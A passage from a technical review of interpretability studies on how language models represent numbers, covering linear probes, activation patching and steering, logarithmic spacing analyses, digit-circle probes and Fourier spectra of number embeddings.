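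The choice between the two scales also affects which errors matter. Suppose a probe estimates log₂ x with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.03. Since 2 to the power 0.03 is about 1.021, a typical error is about 2% of the number, or roughly 0.2 at 10, 10 at 500, and 100 million at 5 billion. Rounded to the nearest integer, the estimate is right about 98% of the time at 10 but only about 4% of the time at 500.

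A probe with these errors recovers the order of numbers much better than their exact values. It would put 500 and 550 in the right order 99.9% of the time, but 500 and 501 only 53% of the time, barely above chance. On the range that Zhu and colleagues used, it would have an R² above 0.9999 but come within 1% of the true value only 37% of the time. They found high correlations but under 50% of estimates within 1%, as one would expect from a decent but noisy logarithmic estimate.

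An estimate like this can still be useful. When Zhu and colleagues added the probe's estimates of a and b, the sums were rarely exact but stayed close to the right answer, while the models' own answers were sometimes very far off.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained the same kind of probe on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% for numbers in simple questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?", with an R² above 0.998. For numbers in real scientific papers, the median error was 19% and R² was 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the better result on the questions to overfitting, because the questions all had the same wording. Even within those questions, a probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation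 reached only 0.34 on decimals.

The estimates also ordered numbers less reliably than in the example. Across Yuchi and colleagues' models, they were no better than chance at ordering two numbers that differed by less than about 15%. Numbers in scientific papers serve as years, measurements, section numbers and much else. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the sizes of these kinds of numbers along different directions, which a single linear probe cannot combine.

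### Changing the hidden states during addition

To test whether the model uses the values that a probe can read, Zhu and colleagues intervened in Mistral 7B while it was adding four-digit numbers, which it usually does correctly. They ran a question with 9999 in place of *a* and saved the hidden states. Then they ran the original question and replaced the hidden state at one position with the saved one. The table shows the results for 5678 + 1234 at layer 8.

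| Position replaced | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 0 |
| all four digits | 11233 | +4321 |
| 5 | 10912 | +4000 |
| 6 | 7212 | +300 |
| 7 | 6932 | +20 |
| 8 | 6913 | +1 |

In the last row, the new hidden state comes from the final 9 of 9999, where a probe can read a value of about 9999. If the model took the number's value from this position, the answer should have jumped to about 11233. Instead it rose by 1, as if the model had taken only the digit 9 from there. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model estimates the number from the digits at each position, without using its estimate from the previous position.

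Across many questions, replacing earlier digits had larger effects, as expected from their place value. But in early layers, replacing the last digit had a larger effect than its place value would predict, and Zhu and colleagues don't know why.

They had also found that a probe could read a at every position after it, including the words between the two numbers. Replacing the hidden states at those words had almost no effect on the answer, so the copies of the number there seem to play little part in the addition. But the original digits were still in place, and the model could have used those instead. The test therefore shows that the model can add without these copies, but it doesn't rule out that the model sometimes uses them.

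The last token of the question was an exception. Before layer 14, replacing its hidden state had very little effect, while replacing the hidden states of the digits had a large effect. After layer 20, the pattern was reversed. By then the model had apparently moved the information needed for the answer to the position where it writes the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to change the answer by moving the hidden state along the probe's direction. They scaled the weights of the probe for the model's own answer to a vector of length 1 and added twice this vector to the hidden state in six consecutive layers. They did this at the last token of the question and again at each new token. They counted an intervention as a success if the answer increased by any amount. Intervening at layers 14 to 19 worked best, succeeding on 73% of 1,000 questions. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519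 went from 6455 to 12515. The same intervention produced gibberish at layers 0 to 5 and changed nothing at layers 25 to 30.

Two comparisons suggest that this success rate depended on the direction of the change, not just on disturbing the hidden state. Stretching the hidden state along its own direction made answers larger much less often, and subtracting the probe's direction made them smaller, with a similar pattern across layers. The probe's direction therefore affects the size of the answer, but it gives only coarse control. When Zhu and colleagues calculated how far to move the hidden state so that the probe would read a particular new value, the model still gave its original answer.

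A direction can be useful for reading a number but not for changing it. Suppose a model stores each number n at the point (n, n²). A probe can read n from the first coordinate alone. But changing 3 to 5 requires moving from (3, 9) to (5, 25), and adding 2 to the first coordinate gives (5, 9), which doesn't represent any number. Zhu and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why they couldn't set an exact value.

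Later work on Llama 3.1 8B makes this more plausible. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the hidden state along this curve from one age to another, the model's answer passed through the ages in between in order, whereas moving it along a straight line made the answer jump between ages that were not neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the differences between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. These measurements come from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so they may not describe the middle layers where Zhu and colleagues had the most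 success.

### Birth years, populations and other remembered numbers

When asked "In what year was Karl Popper born?", Llama 2 13B correctly answers 1902, although the question contains no number. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked for the size of such remembered numbers in the hidden state at the last token of the person's or place's name. It covered birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each.

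Their probe was a partial least squares regression, which looked for a few directions along which the hidden states vary together with the model's numerical answer, whether or not that answer was correct. With seven directions out of a possible 5,120, the probe predicted Llama 2 13B's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Probes with shuffled answers or random vectors failed. Two or three directions were generally enough to reach 80% of the best R², so a small part of the hidden state holds most of the readable information.

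Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the hidden states along single directions, in five layers about a third of the way through the model. Along one of the birth-year directions, the model's answer for Popper's year of birth went from 1880 at one extreme through 1902 to 2012 at the other. They measured the effect with Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer, which was 0.98 for Popper. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be high even when the steps are very uneven. It was also 0.98 for the population of the German town of Zittau, although the smallest upward push changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and stronger ones changed it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion.

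Heinzerling and Inui note that 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion have been the populations of China and the world, and suggest that the model's answers tend toward such common figures. Another possible cause is that pushing the hidden states in a straight line moves them off the curve on which they normally lie, as Wurgaft and colleagues found for age. Nobody seems to have tested this for populations.

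Over 100 people or places that the regression had not used, the average correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. So elevation, the hardest property to read, was one of the easiest to change. This is further evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extends the method to questions that compare two people or places. Moving one hidden state along such directions also affected the answer, though the advantage over a baseline was smaller for latitude.

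Directions found for one property also affect others. Pushing along a birth-year direction changed the answers to questions about death years too, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since people born later usually die later. But in Llama 2 7B the average effect on other properties was 0.53, not far below the 0.65 for the intended one. In the 13B model the gap was wider, 0.58 against 0.85. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general direction from small to large, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question, while the larger one also has directions for particular properties. This resembles Krajcsi and Kojouharova's proposal that people associate numerals with "small" and "large", although here the model would associate people and places, rather than numerals, with size.

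Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about birth years, a probe trained on the years people started work ranked the people more accurately than a probe trained on birth years. In Llama 3.1 8B, this probe mostly tracked birth year. Its estimates had a correlation above 0.4 with birth year after controlling for the start of work, and below 0.2 with the start of work after controlling for birth year. A researcher who tested only the start of work would have wrongly concluded that the probe had found a direction for that attribute.

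Unrelated numbers in the prompt can also shift the value a probe reads. Takagi and colleagues put up to eight example questions with answers before the real question, each about a different person or place. With more examples, the models' answers moved more with the average of the example answers, and this effect was stronger in smaller models. With eight examples, the value a probe read from the hidden state at the final question mark also shifted.

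## Measuring distances between numbers: is the spacing logarithmic?

A probe cannot show how a model spaces numbers, because the researcher chooses the scale in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did with log₂ x. Two other methods measure the spacing without a preset scale. One is to find the direction along which the hidden states vary most and look at where the numbers fall along it. The other is to measure the distance between every pair of hidden states and compare the results with the distances that different spacing rules predict. Studies using each method have reported a logarithmic number line, but the result depends heavily on which numbers they tested.

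### The main axis of the hidden states

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, without using the numbers they represent. Projecting them onto this direction, the main axis, gives each number a single coordinate.

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025; also cited as AlQuabeh et al.) did this for six open models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They used clusters of numbers: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on around each higher power of ten. Each prompt gave three random numbers with their copies, then the number of interest, as in "7=7, 103=103, 995=995, 1004=". They recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign and kept only the numbers the model then copied correctly.

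To measure order, they took Spearman's rank correlation between the numbers and their positions on the axis. To measure spacing, they averaged the positions within each cluster and fitted the gaps between successive averages:

f(i+1) − f(i) ≈ α·βⁱ,

where f(i) is the average position of cluster i. This β, the scaling index, is the ratio of each gap to the one before. If it equals 1, the gaps between 10, 100 and 1,000 are equal, which is logarithmic spacing. Values below 1 mean even stronger compression. The convention differs from that for the exponent of a power law, where 1 means even spacing. Here, even spacing would give an index of 10, and positions that grow as n to the power p would give 10 to the power p.

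The table shows results from the layer where each projection captured the most. The last column comes from partial least squares, the method that Heinzerling and Inui used, fitted here to the numbers' values.

| Model | Order, numbers | Order, letter strings | Scaling index, main axis | Scaling index, axis fitted to values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
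| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

Five of the six models place the numbers nearly in order along the main axis, and no index is close to 10. Even an index of 1.33 corresponds to a power of only about 0.12, which is close to logarithmic, although AlquBoj and colleagues describe the higher values as approaching linear spacing.

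The clusters make these results hard to interpret, however. The average number of digits rises by about one from each cluster to the next, so an axis that reflected only the length of the numeral would have equal gaps between clusters and an index of about 1. With four clusters, it would also reach a rank correlation of about 0.95, even if numbers of the same length were in random order. The figures in the table therefore fit a logarithmic number line, but they also roughly fit a count of digits.

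To control for length, AlquBoj and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths. They ranked the strings as if they were numbers in base 26, so longer strings mostly counted as larger. The order correlation was 0.89 in both Pythia and Mistral, even though the strings have no numerical size, so the main axis in those two models can evidently follow length. Llama 2 and GPT-2 Large ordered the letter strings poorly, so length is a less likely explanation there, although a model could represent the length of numerals without representing the length of random letter strings.

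The main axis accounted for 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers but only 16% to 24% for letters, which AlquBoj and colleagues take as evidence that numbers naturally lie along a line. But random letter strings differ from each other in more ways than numbers do, and the numbers in one cluster share many of their digits, so one would expect such a difference even without a number line.

Llama 3.1 8B is the clear exception, with an order correlation of 0.41 for numbers, below its 0.56 for letters. Its scaling index means little, since the index assumes that the positions rise with the numbers. The model did contain information about order, because the axis fitted to the values, in a slightly later layer, ordered the numbers with a correlation of 0.93. But that information didn't lie along the direction of greatest variation in the layer that AlquBoj and colleagues selected.

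### Why a fitted axis gives different spacing

On the axis fitted to the numbers' values, the scaling index was higher in all six models. In Mistral it rose from 1.05 to 14.87, with a standard deviation of 8.28 across runs, so the fitted axis was compatible with an evenly spaced number line.

The reason is that a few clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions don't have one true spacing along a line. For example, four points that form a pyramid can line up in any order and with any spacing, depending on the direction they are viewed from. A method that uses the numbers' values tends to find a direction that matches them, and with untransformed values the largest cluster has by far the most influence. Partial least squares with one component is restricted in which directions it can produce, which may be why most of the indices ended up between 1 and 10.

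AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that the fitted projection distorts the intrinsic spacing and that PCA preserves it. PCA is not fitted to the numbers' values, but its main axis depends on which numbers the researcher includes, and here 40% to 69% of the variance lay in other directions. Neither projection shows which direction the model uses.

AlquBoj and colleagues posted the only version of their paper in February 2025, but two of them later used the method again with new co-authors. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, measured the scaling index in nine base models (models without further training to follow instructions). Models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. This suggests that the index measures something relevant to behaviour, though better models could have both properties for other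 reasons.

### Comparing all pairwise distances

The second method, representational similarity analysis, uses the distances between hidden states instead of projecting them onto a single line. Neuroscientists developed it for brain recordings. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterising a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of responses and correlates these distances with the ones a theory predicts.

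Logarithmic and even spacing can rank the same pairs of numbers differently by distance. On an evenly spaced line, 700 and 1,000 are much further apart than 1 and 10, but on a logarithmic line the distance between 700 and 1,000 is less than a sixth of the distance between 1 and 10.

Cacioli applied this method to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences such as "The number 80 is a quantity". Averaging over the sentences gave one vector per number at each layer, and 26 vectors make 325 pairs. Cacioli then fitted three laws to the distances d:

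- linear: d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|
- logarithmic: d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|
- power: d = a + b·|n₁^β − n₂^β|

In the layers of Llama where the fit was best, the logarithmic law had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96, while the linear law had an R² of 0.14 to 0.32 and a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.69. The 325 distances between 26 numbers are not independent observations, so Cacioli tested significance by shuffling the number labels 10,000 times. The logarithmic law did better than the linear one in every layer of the second half of both models, with both distance measures.

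A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern but a weaker fit. Outside its last layer, R² reached 0.54 and the rank correlation reached 0.79, so the fit leaves much of the variation in Qwen's distances unexplained.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so any rule under which distance rises with the difference between two numbers would get the same 0.51 to 0.69 as the linear law. Cacioli's result is good evidence that, across three orders of magnitude, distances in Llama follow the ratio of two numbers much more closely than their difference. It is weaker evidence that the spacing is exactly logarithmic, and Cacioli grants that other smooth compressions would produce similar correlations.

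The fitted exponent of the power law was about 0.01 in all three models, which is practically logarithmic. But because the models are quite different, the shared value looks more like the lower limit of the fitting program's search range than a measurement. If it was a limit, the true compression could be even stronger than logarithmic, as AlquBoj and colleagues' indices below 1 suggest for some models.

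Cacioli sees these results as resolving a contradiction with Zhu and colleagues, but this part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues as finding that a linear target suited their probe better than a logarithmic one. Their probe predicted the logarithm, and they used "linearly" to describe how the probe extracts the value, not how the numbers are spaced.

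### Digit count, frequency and hidden periods

Larger numbers have more digits and occur less often in text, and either fact could produce distances that look logarithmic. Cacioli tested both.

To test whether digit count explains the logarithmic pattern, Cacioli entered logarithmic distance and the difference in the number of digits into one regression. Logarithmic distance explained 55–63% of the variation left over by digit count, and digit count explained 8–15% of the variation left over by logarithmic distance (partial R²). The regression can separate the two because, unlike AlquBoj and colleagues' clusters, these 26 numbers include many of the same length, such as 20 and 90. Over this range, digit count explains some additional variation but doesn't account for the logarithmic pattern.

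The test for frequency is less convincing. Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose probabilities roughly matched those of the numbers and measured the distances between them in the same way. The distances had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank, and 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning. Frequency alone evidently doesn't arrange nouns along a line. But nouns differ in so many ways that a frequency component could easily be hidden by the other differences, while it might be detectable among numbers, which are used much more alike.

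The 26 numbers also can't separate the two explanations directly, because in the web text that Cacioli counted, frequency falls roughly as a power of the value, so differences in log frequency are nearly proportional to differences in log value. A better test would use numbers that break this pattern, such as 100, which is probably more common than 97. Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect how frequent the tokens are. That claim is about the vectors before the first layer, while Cacioli's main results come from the second half of the network, so the two are compatible.

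The choice of numbers also hides any feature that repeats every 10 numbers. Every number that Cacioli tested from 20 upward is a multiple of 10. Including 10 itself, 16 of the tested numbers would lie at the same point on a circle of period 10. Such a circle would add nothing to the 120 distances between those numbers, out of 325 in total, however prominent it was in the model. A feature that separates odd from even numbers would also add nothing to those 120 distances.

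Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure in what the laws left unexplained only if the best law had an R² below 0.20 in most layers. R² never fell that low, so Cacioli did not run the check. (The paper gives 0.68 as the lowest R² in one place and as the lowest rank correlation in another.) The paper reports no evidence of periodic encoding, but a model that combined a strong logarithmic line with smaller circles would also have an R² well above 0.20, so the check would be skipped for that model too. Kadlčík and colleagues showed that the number embeddings of larger models, including Llama 3 70B, do contain wave patterns of this kind.

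Cacioli also reports logarithmic spacing for durations from one second to one year and lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. However, the phrases for these quantities mixed units, and a control showed that hidden states were less similar for the same quantity in two different units than for two different quantities in the same unit. The hidden states seem to reflect the wording more than the duration or length itself, so this is weak support for a general scale of magnitude.

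### Distances between nearby numbers

A logarithmic law that works from 1 to 1,000 may not accurately describe the difference between 78 and 80. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested two short ranges, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130, and compared the logarithmic law with a version that adds 1 to the distance whenever one number has more digits than the other. The table gives the highest rank correlation in each model.

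| Model | 4–20, log only | 4–20, log and digit count | 70–130, log only | 70–130, log and digit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Between 70 and 130, the logarithmic law fits poorly on its own. Even spacing would hardly fit better, because a logarithm is nearly straight over such a short range. Most of the differences between these numbers' vectors must come from something else. The number of digits is only part of it, since even the combined law reaches just 0.32 in Mistral. The earlier finding that digit count plays a minor role therefore holds when the numbers span three orders of magnitude, but not around 100.

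Cacioli concludes that the effect of an extra digit is 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10. This comparison is unfair because adding 1 for an extra digit changes the predictions more when the logarithmic distances are smaller. With natural logarithms, the distance between 4 and 20 is 1.61, so the added 1 changes the predictions moderately. The distance between 70 and 130 is only 0.62, so the added 1 exceeds every logarithmic distance in that range, and the prediction becomes almost entirely a split between two-digit and three-digit numbers.

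The jump is real, at least at 10, where the step from 9 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbours. Steps around 15 showed no such peak. Cacioli attributes the jump to the form of the input, such as the change from one character to two. This can't be right for Llama 3, which receives "9" and "10" as one token each and never processes their characters. Llama must have learned that two-digit numbers belong together from how they are used in text.

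In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen 2.5 sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and sequences, using the numbers 1 to 9. They used the cosine similarity between two numbers' hidden states as a stand-in for human reaction times. Similarity fell steadily with both the difference and the ratio between two numbers. Difference and ratio are closely related over such a short range, so this result doesn't show whether the spacing is logarithmic or even.

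The size effect is somewhat more informative. Here it means that two larger numbers are more similar than two smaller numbers with the same difference. However, cosine similarity can produce this effect even with equal steps, as in Zorzi and Butterworth's code. BERT showed the effect in every kind of sentence that Hu and colleagues compared. Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training on mathematics, showed it in sentences like "A number bigger than two is three" but not in the corresponding "smaller" sentences. The spacing can therefore change with the sentence, even for the same digits in the same model.

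Hu and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen2.5-Math that separates odd from even numbers. The angle between it and the direction for size was 88.8 degrees, so the two are almost independent. Such a direction makes 3 more similar to 5, and less similar to 4, than size alone would.

On an ordinary logarithmic number line, later years would lie slightly closer together, but models can show the opposite pattern. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small appear to follow a logarithmic scale with larger gaps between more recent years. *The Other Mind* offers a possible explanation. In similarity ratings from larger models, distances between years shrank logarithmically as the years got further from a reference year, rather than as the numbers grew. The starting point of a logarithmic scale for years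 therefore need not be zero.

AlquBoj and colleagues also tested birth years in Llama 3.1 8B and reported strong compression, with a scaling index of 0.50. But they divided the answers into four equally sized groups instead of clusters around powers of ten, and with such groups an index of 1 no longer means logarithmic spacing. Logarithmic spacing also could not explain a value of 0.50, because the logarithm of the year is nearly a straight line over a few centuries.

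### Similarity as numbers and as strings

Two numerals can also be similar because they share digits. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Turning 78 into 80 takes two changes, but turning it into 28 or 178 takes only one.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested how far this affects models' judgments. They asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. This requires no access to the internals, so they could include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside open models. They compared the ratings with the Levenshtein distance and with a numerical distance,

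d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

leaving out a tiny constant that handles zero. This simplifies to one minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it depends only on the ratio.

On average, the two distances together explained 73% of the variance in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61%, and string distance alone 21%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the ratio-based distance with the difference |x − y|, the combined figure fell to 57%. So the ratings, like the hidden-state distances, follow ratios more than differences. But they also depend on how the numbers are written in digits, an effect that Cacioli's round numbers could largely hide. For example, any two of the numbers 20, 30 and so on up to 90 are one substitution apart.

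The question "How similar are the two numbers?" is ambiguous, so a model that compares digits isn't strictly wrong. To clarify it, Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as int(78) or str(78), programming notation for an integer or a string of characters. The share explained by string distance alone fell to 16% with int and rose to 31% with str, but both kinds of similarity remained under either notation. Visible traces of string distance also remained when they asked GPT-4o how close the numbers were instead of how similar.

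The mixture of numerical and string distance also appears inside a model. Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, at the end of the prompt, to predict each kind of distance between the two numbers in the question. They used 9,500 pairs for training and tested the probes on all 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500. The predictions of the probe for numerical distance correlated with that distance at 0.92, but also with string distance at 0.39. The two distances correlate only weakly with each other (0.27), and this overlap does not explain the probe's correlation with string distance, which is practically unchanged, at about 0.39, after controlling for numerical distance. At the end of the prompt, however, the model is about to give its rating, so the probes may reflect the answer it is preparing more than how it stores each number.

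String similarity can also lead to mistakes. In another test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes held a compound at a concentration closer to a target, such as 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37% of such questions, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. The rates were 11% and 19% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.02% and 0.41% for GPT-4o. String distance had strongly influenced GPT-4o's similarity ratings, so a model can mix the two kinds of similarity in its ratings and still almost always choose correctly when the task makes clear that size matters.

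Opitz and Michail found that the similarities text embedding models assign to numbers follow string distance more closely than numerical distance. This was also true of recent models built on large language models.

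## Recovering exact numbers with digit circles and sine waves

Regression probes recover the rough size of a number but not its exact value. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the estimates came within 1% of the true number. Yet many open models add exactly. When Kadlčík and colleagues had models add two numbers below 500, Llama 3 8B got only 0.24% of the sums wrong, and Microsoft's Phi 4 had an error rate that rounded to 0.00%. Estimates that are off by 1% can't produce sums this accurate, so the models must contain more exact information than these probes recover.

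A regression probe can miss a number's exact value partly because its training gains almost nothing from getting the last digit right. Among the integers from 0 to 999, the units digit accounts for only 0.01% of the variance, so a probe that ignored it could still reach an R² of 0.9999. Researchers have tried two kinds of probe that avoid this problem. One reads each digit separately, and the other compares a number's vector with a set of sine waves.

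### Errors that follow the digits

Levy and Geva began by testing Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When they varied the length of the sums from four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the units digit. GPT-4o was so accurate on short sums that they had to give it sums of 15 numbers, but its errors were also mostly multiples of 10.

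If the model worked with one noisy estimate of the total, it would often miss by 1 or 2 instead. The errors are therefore evidence against a simple number line, but they don't show that the model stores the digits of its inputs separately. The answer could also be off by 10 or 100 because the model makes a mistake in carrying from one column to the next, or because it gets the units digit exactly right and only estimates the rest. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which looks for separate circuits for each digit position, cites an earlier finding that one pathway estimates the rough size of the result and another produces its units digit.

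A comparison task avoids the problem of carrying. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right for 94% of the pairs that differ in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. On a linear or logarithmic number line, 121 and 921 are much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122, but the model was slightly less accurate when the hundreds differed than when the units did.

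### Reading one digit at a time

To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numerals up to 2000, one at a time and without any other text. They took the hidden state h at the last token and trained a separate probe for each digit position. The probe is a matrix P with two rows, so it turns h into a point in a plane. Training minimises

Σ ‖P·h − [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]‖²,

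where t is the digit and b the base, which is 10 for ordinary decimal digits. To read a digit, one takes the angle of the point P·h and multiplies it by b/2π. In base 10 the digits lie 36 degrees apart, so the reading is right if the angle is off by less than 18 degrees.

Levy and Geva (2025) trained on 1,800 numbers, tested on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. They also repeated the test in other bases. The table shows some of their results, averaged over all layers from the third onward.

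| Base | Digits needed for 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the best layer, accuracy in base 10 was 0.96 for Llama and 1.00 for Mistral. Mistral receives the digits as separate tokens, so it only has to carry the earlier ones forward to the last position, which takes about three layers. Llama's result is more surprising because it receives 375 as a single token. It must have learned from text that the number contains a 3, a 7 and a 5.

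In base 2,000, the whole number is one digit, which the probe has to read from one angle. It succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence that the models do not store the value precisely enough for arithmetic. But 2,000 positions on one circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe has to be 200 times as precise as when it reads a decimal digit. The failure shows that one angle doesn't contain the exact number, but several imprecise readings of the value might together identify it.

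The result for base 5 suggests that they can. In base 5, 3 is written 03 and 7 is written 12, although both have a decimal tens digit of 0. The second base-5 digit depends on the decimal tens and units together. If the hidden state were just a sum of separate codes for each decimal digit, a probe that forms weighted sums would get this second digit right only about half the time, and the third less often. Yet the probes read all the base-5 digits correctly in 67% and 72% of cases, so the hidden states must contain more than separate digit circles. Waves that depend on the entire number and repeat every 5, 25 and 125 numbers would explain this. These periods divide 1,000, as 10 and 100 do, but the corresponding periods for base 9 (9, 81 and 729) do not.

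The decimal probes could also be partly detecting such waves. On a wave with period 100, the numbers from 70 to 79 cover an arc of about 32 degrees, and a probe can assign the tens digit 7 to everything in that arc. A probe for the tens digit can therefore succeed whether the model has a true tens-digit circle or a smooth wave. With a smooth wave, most errors should involve numbers that end in 9 or 0, because neighbors such as 79 and 80 lie close together on the wave. Levy and Geva don't report which numbers their probes misread.

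### Turning 375 into 325

If the model reads numbers from these circles, changing the hidden state should change the number in a predictable way. The digits of 375 lie at 3 × 36 = 108 degrees, 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 5 × 36 = 180 degrees, each on its own circle. Turning the tens digit by half a circle moves it from 252 to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of the digit 2. The model should then treat 375 as 325.

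Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B with questions like "375+0=", which the model normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they reversed the sign of the part of the hidden state that lies along the two directions of a digit's probe, which turns the digit 180 degrees around its circle. They also multiplied the reversed part by 19, in case other copies of the number outweighed it. They chose 19 because it was the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They did this once for each digit of each number from 0 to 999.

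| Digit changed | Exactly the predicted number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

They count an answer as "close" if it is nearer to the predicted number than an answer with the changed digit off by one would be. For the units digit, only the exact answer qualifies, so the 50% figure must also include answers that are off by one, as their own explanation of the term suggests.

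For comparison, moving the hidden state along a linear probe's direction gave the exact result less than 1% of the time, and a random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The second figure is a weak standard, though, because replacing the tens digit of 375 with a random other digit and leaving the rest alone would give 325 one time in nine, or 11%. The exact results are about as good as this, so by themselves they show that the probe's directions affect the right digit, but not that the angle determines its value. The close results are somewhat better evidence for the angle. A random new units digit would be within one step of the prediction about a third of the time, compared with the 50% observed. Levy and Geva don't report how often the intervention changed only the intended digit, which would help in interpreting these results.

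They conclude that the model uses the digit circles, but may also represent the number in other ways or may already have passed some information on before layer 3.

### The Fourier spectrum of number embeddings

One can also look for repeating patterns without deciding on a base in advance. The tool for this is the Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly a set of number vectors repeats at each possible period. For the N numbers from 0 to N − 1 with embeddings e(n), *Convergent Evolution* gives it as

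F(T) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi·n/T),

where T is the period and i is the square root of −1. The exponential is the position of n on a circle of period T, written as a complex number. If the embeddings have no pattern that repeats every T numbers, the terms point in all directions and mostly cancel. If they do, the terms reinforce each other and the squared length ‖F(T)‖² has a peak at T.

For the tokens from 0 to 999, the spectrum has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained model that *Convergent Evolution* examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and even in GloVe vectors. These peaks do not guarantee that a probe can read the digit, since the plain counts of numbers in text produce peaks at the same periods. But they do show that a code for the units digit would need more than a single circle, which would produce a peak only at 10. The peak at 5 means that the embeddings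 also contain a wave that completes two turns in every ten numbers, and the peak at 2 means that odd and even numbers differ.

This might be one reason the digit flip so often missed by one. Changing 7 to 2 also changes the digit from odd to even. If the model has a separate direction for odd and even, like the one Hu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math, flipping the circle doesn't change that direction. The circle then indicates 2 while the other direction still indicates an odd digit, and the nearest odd digits to 2 are 1 and 3.

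### A probe built from sine waves

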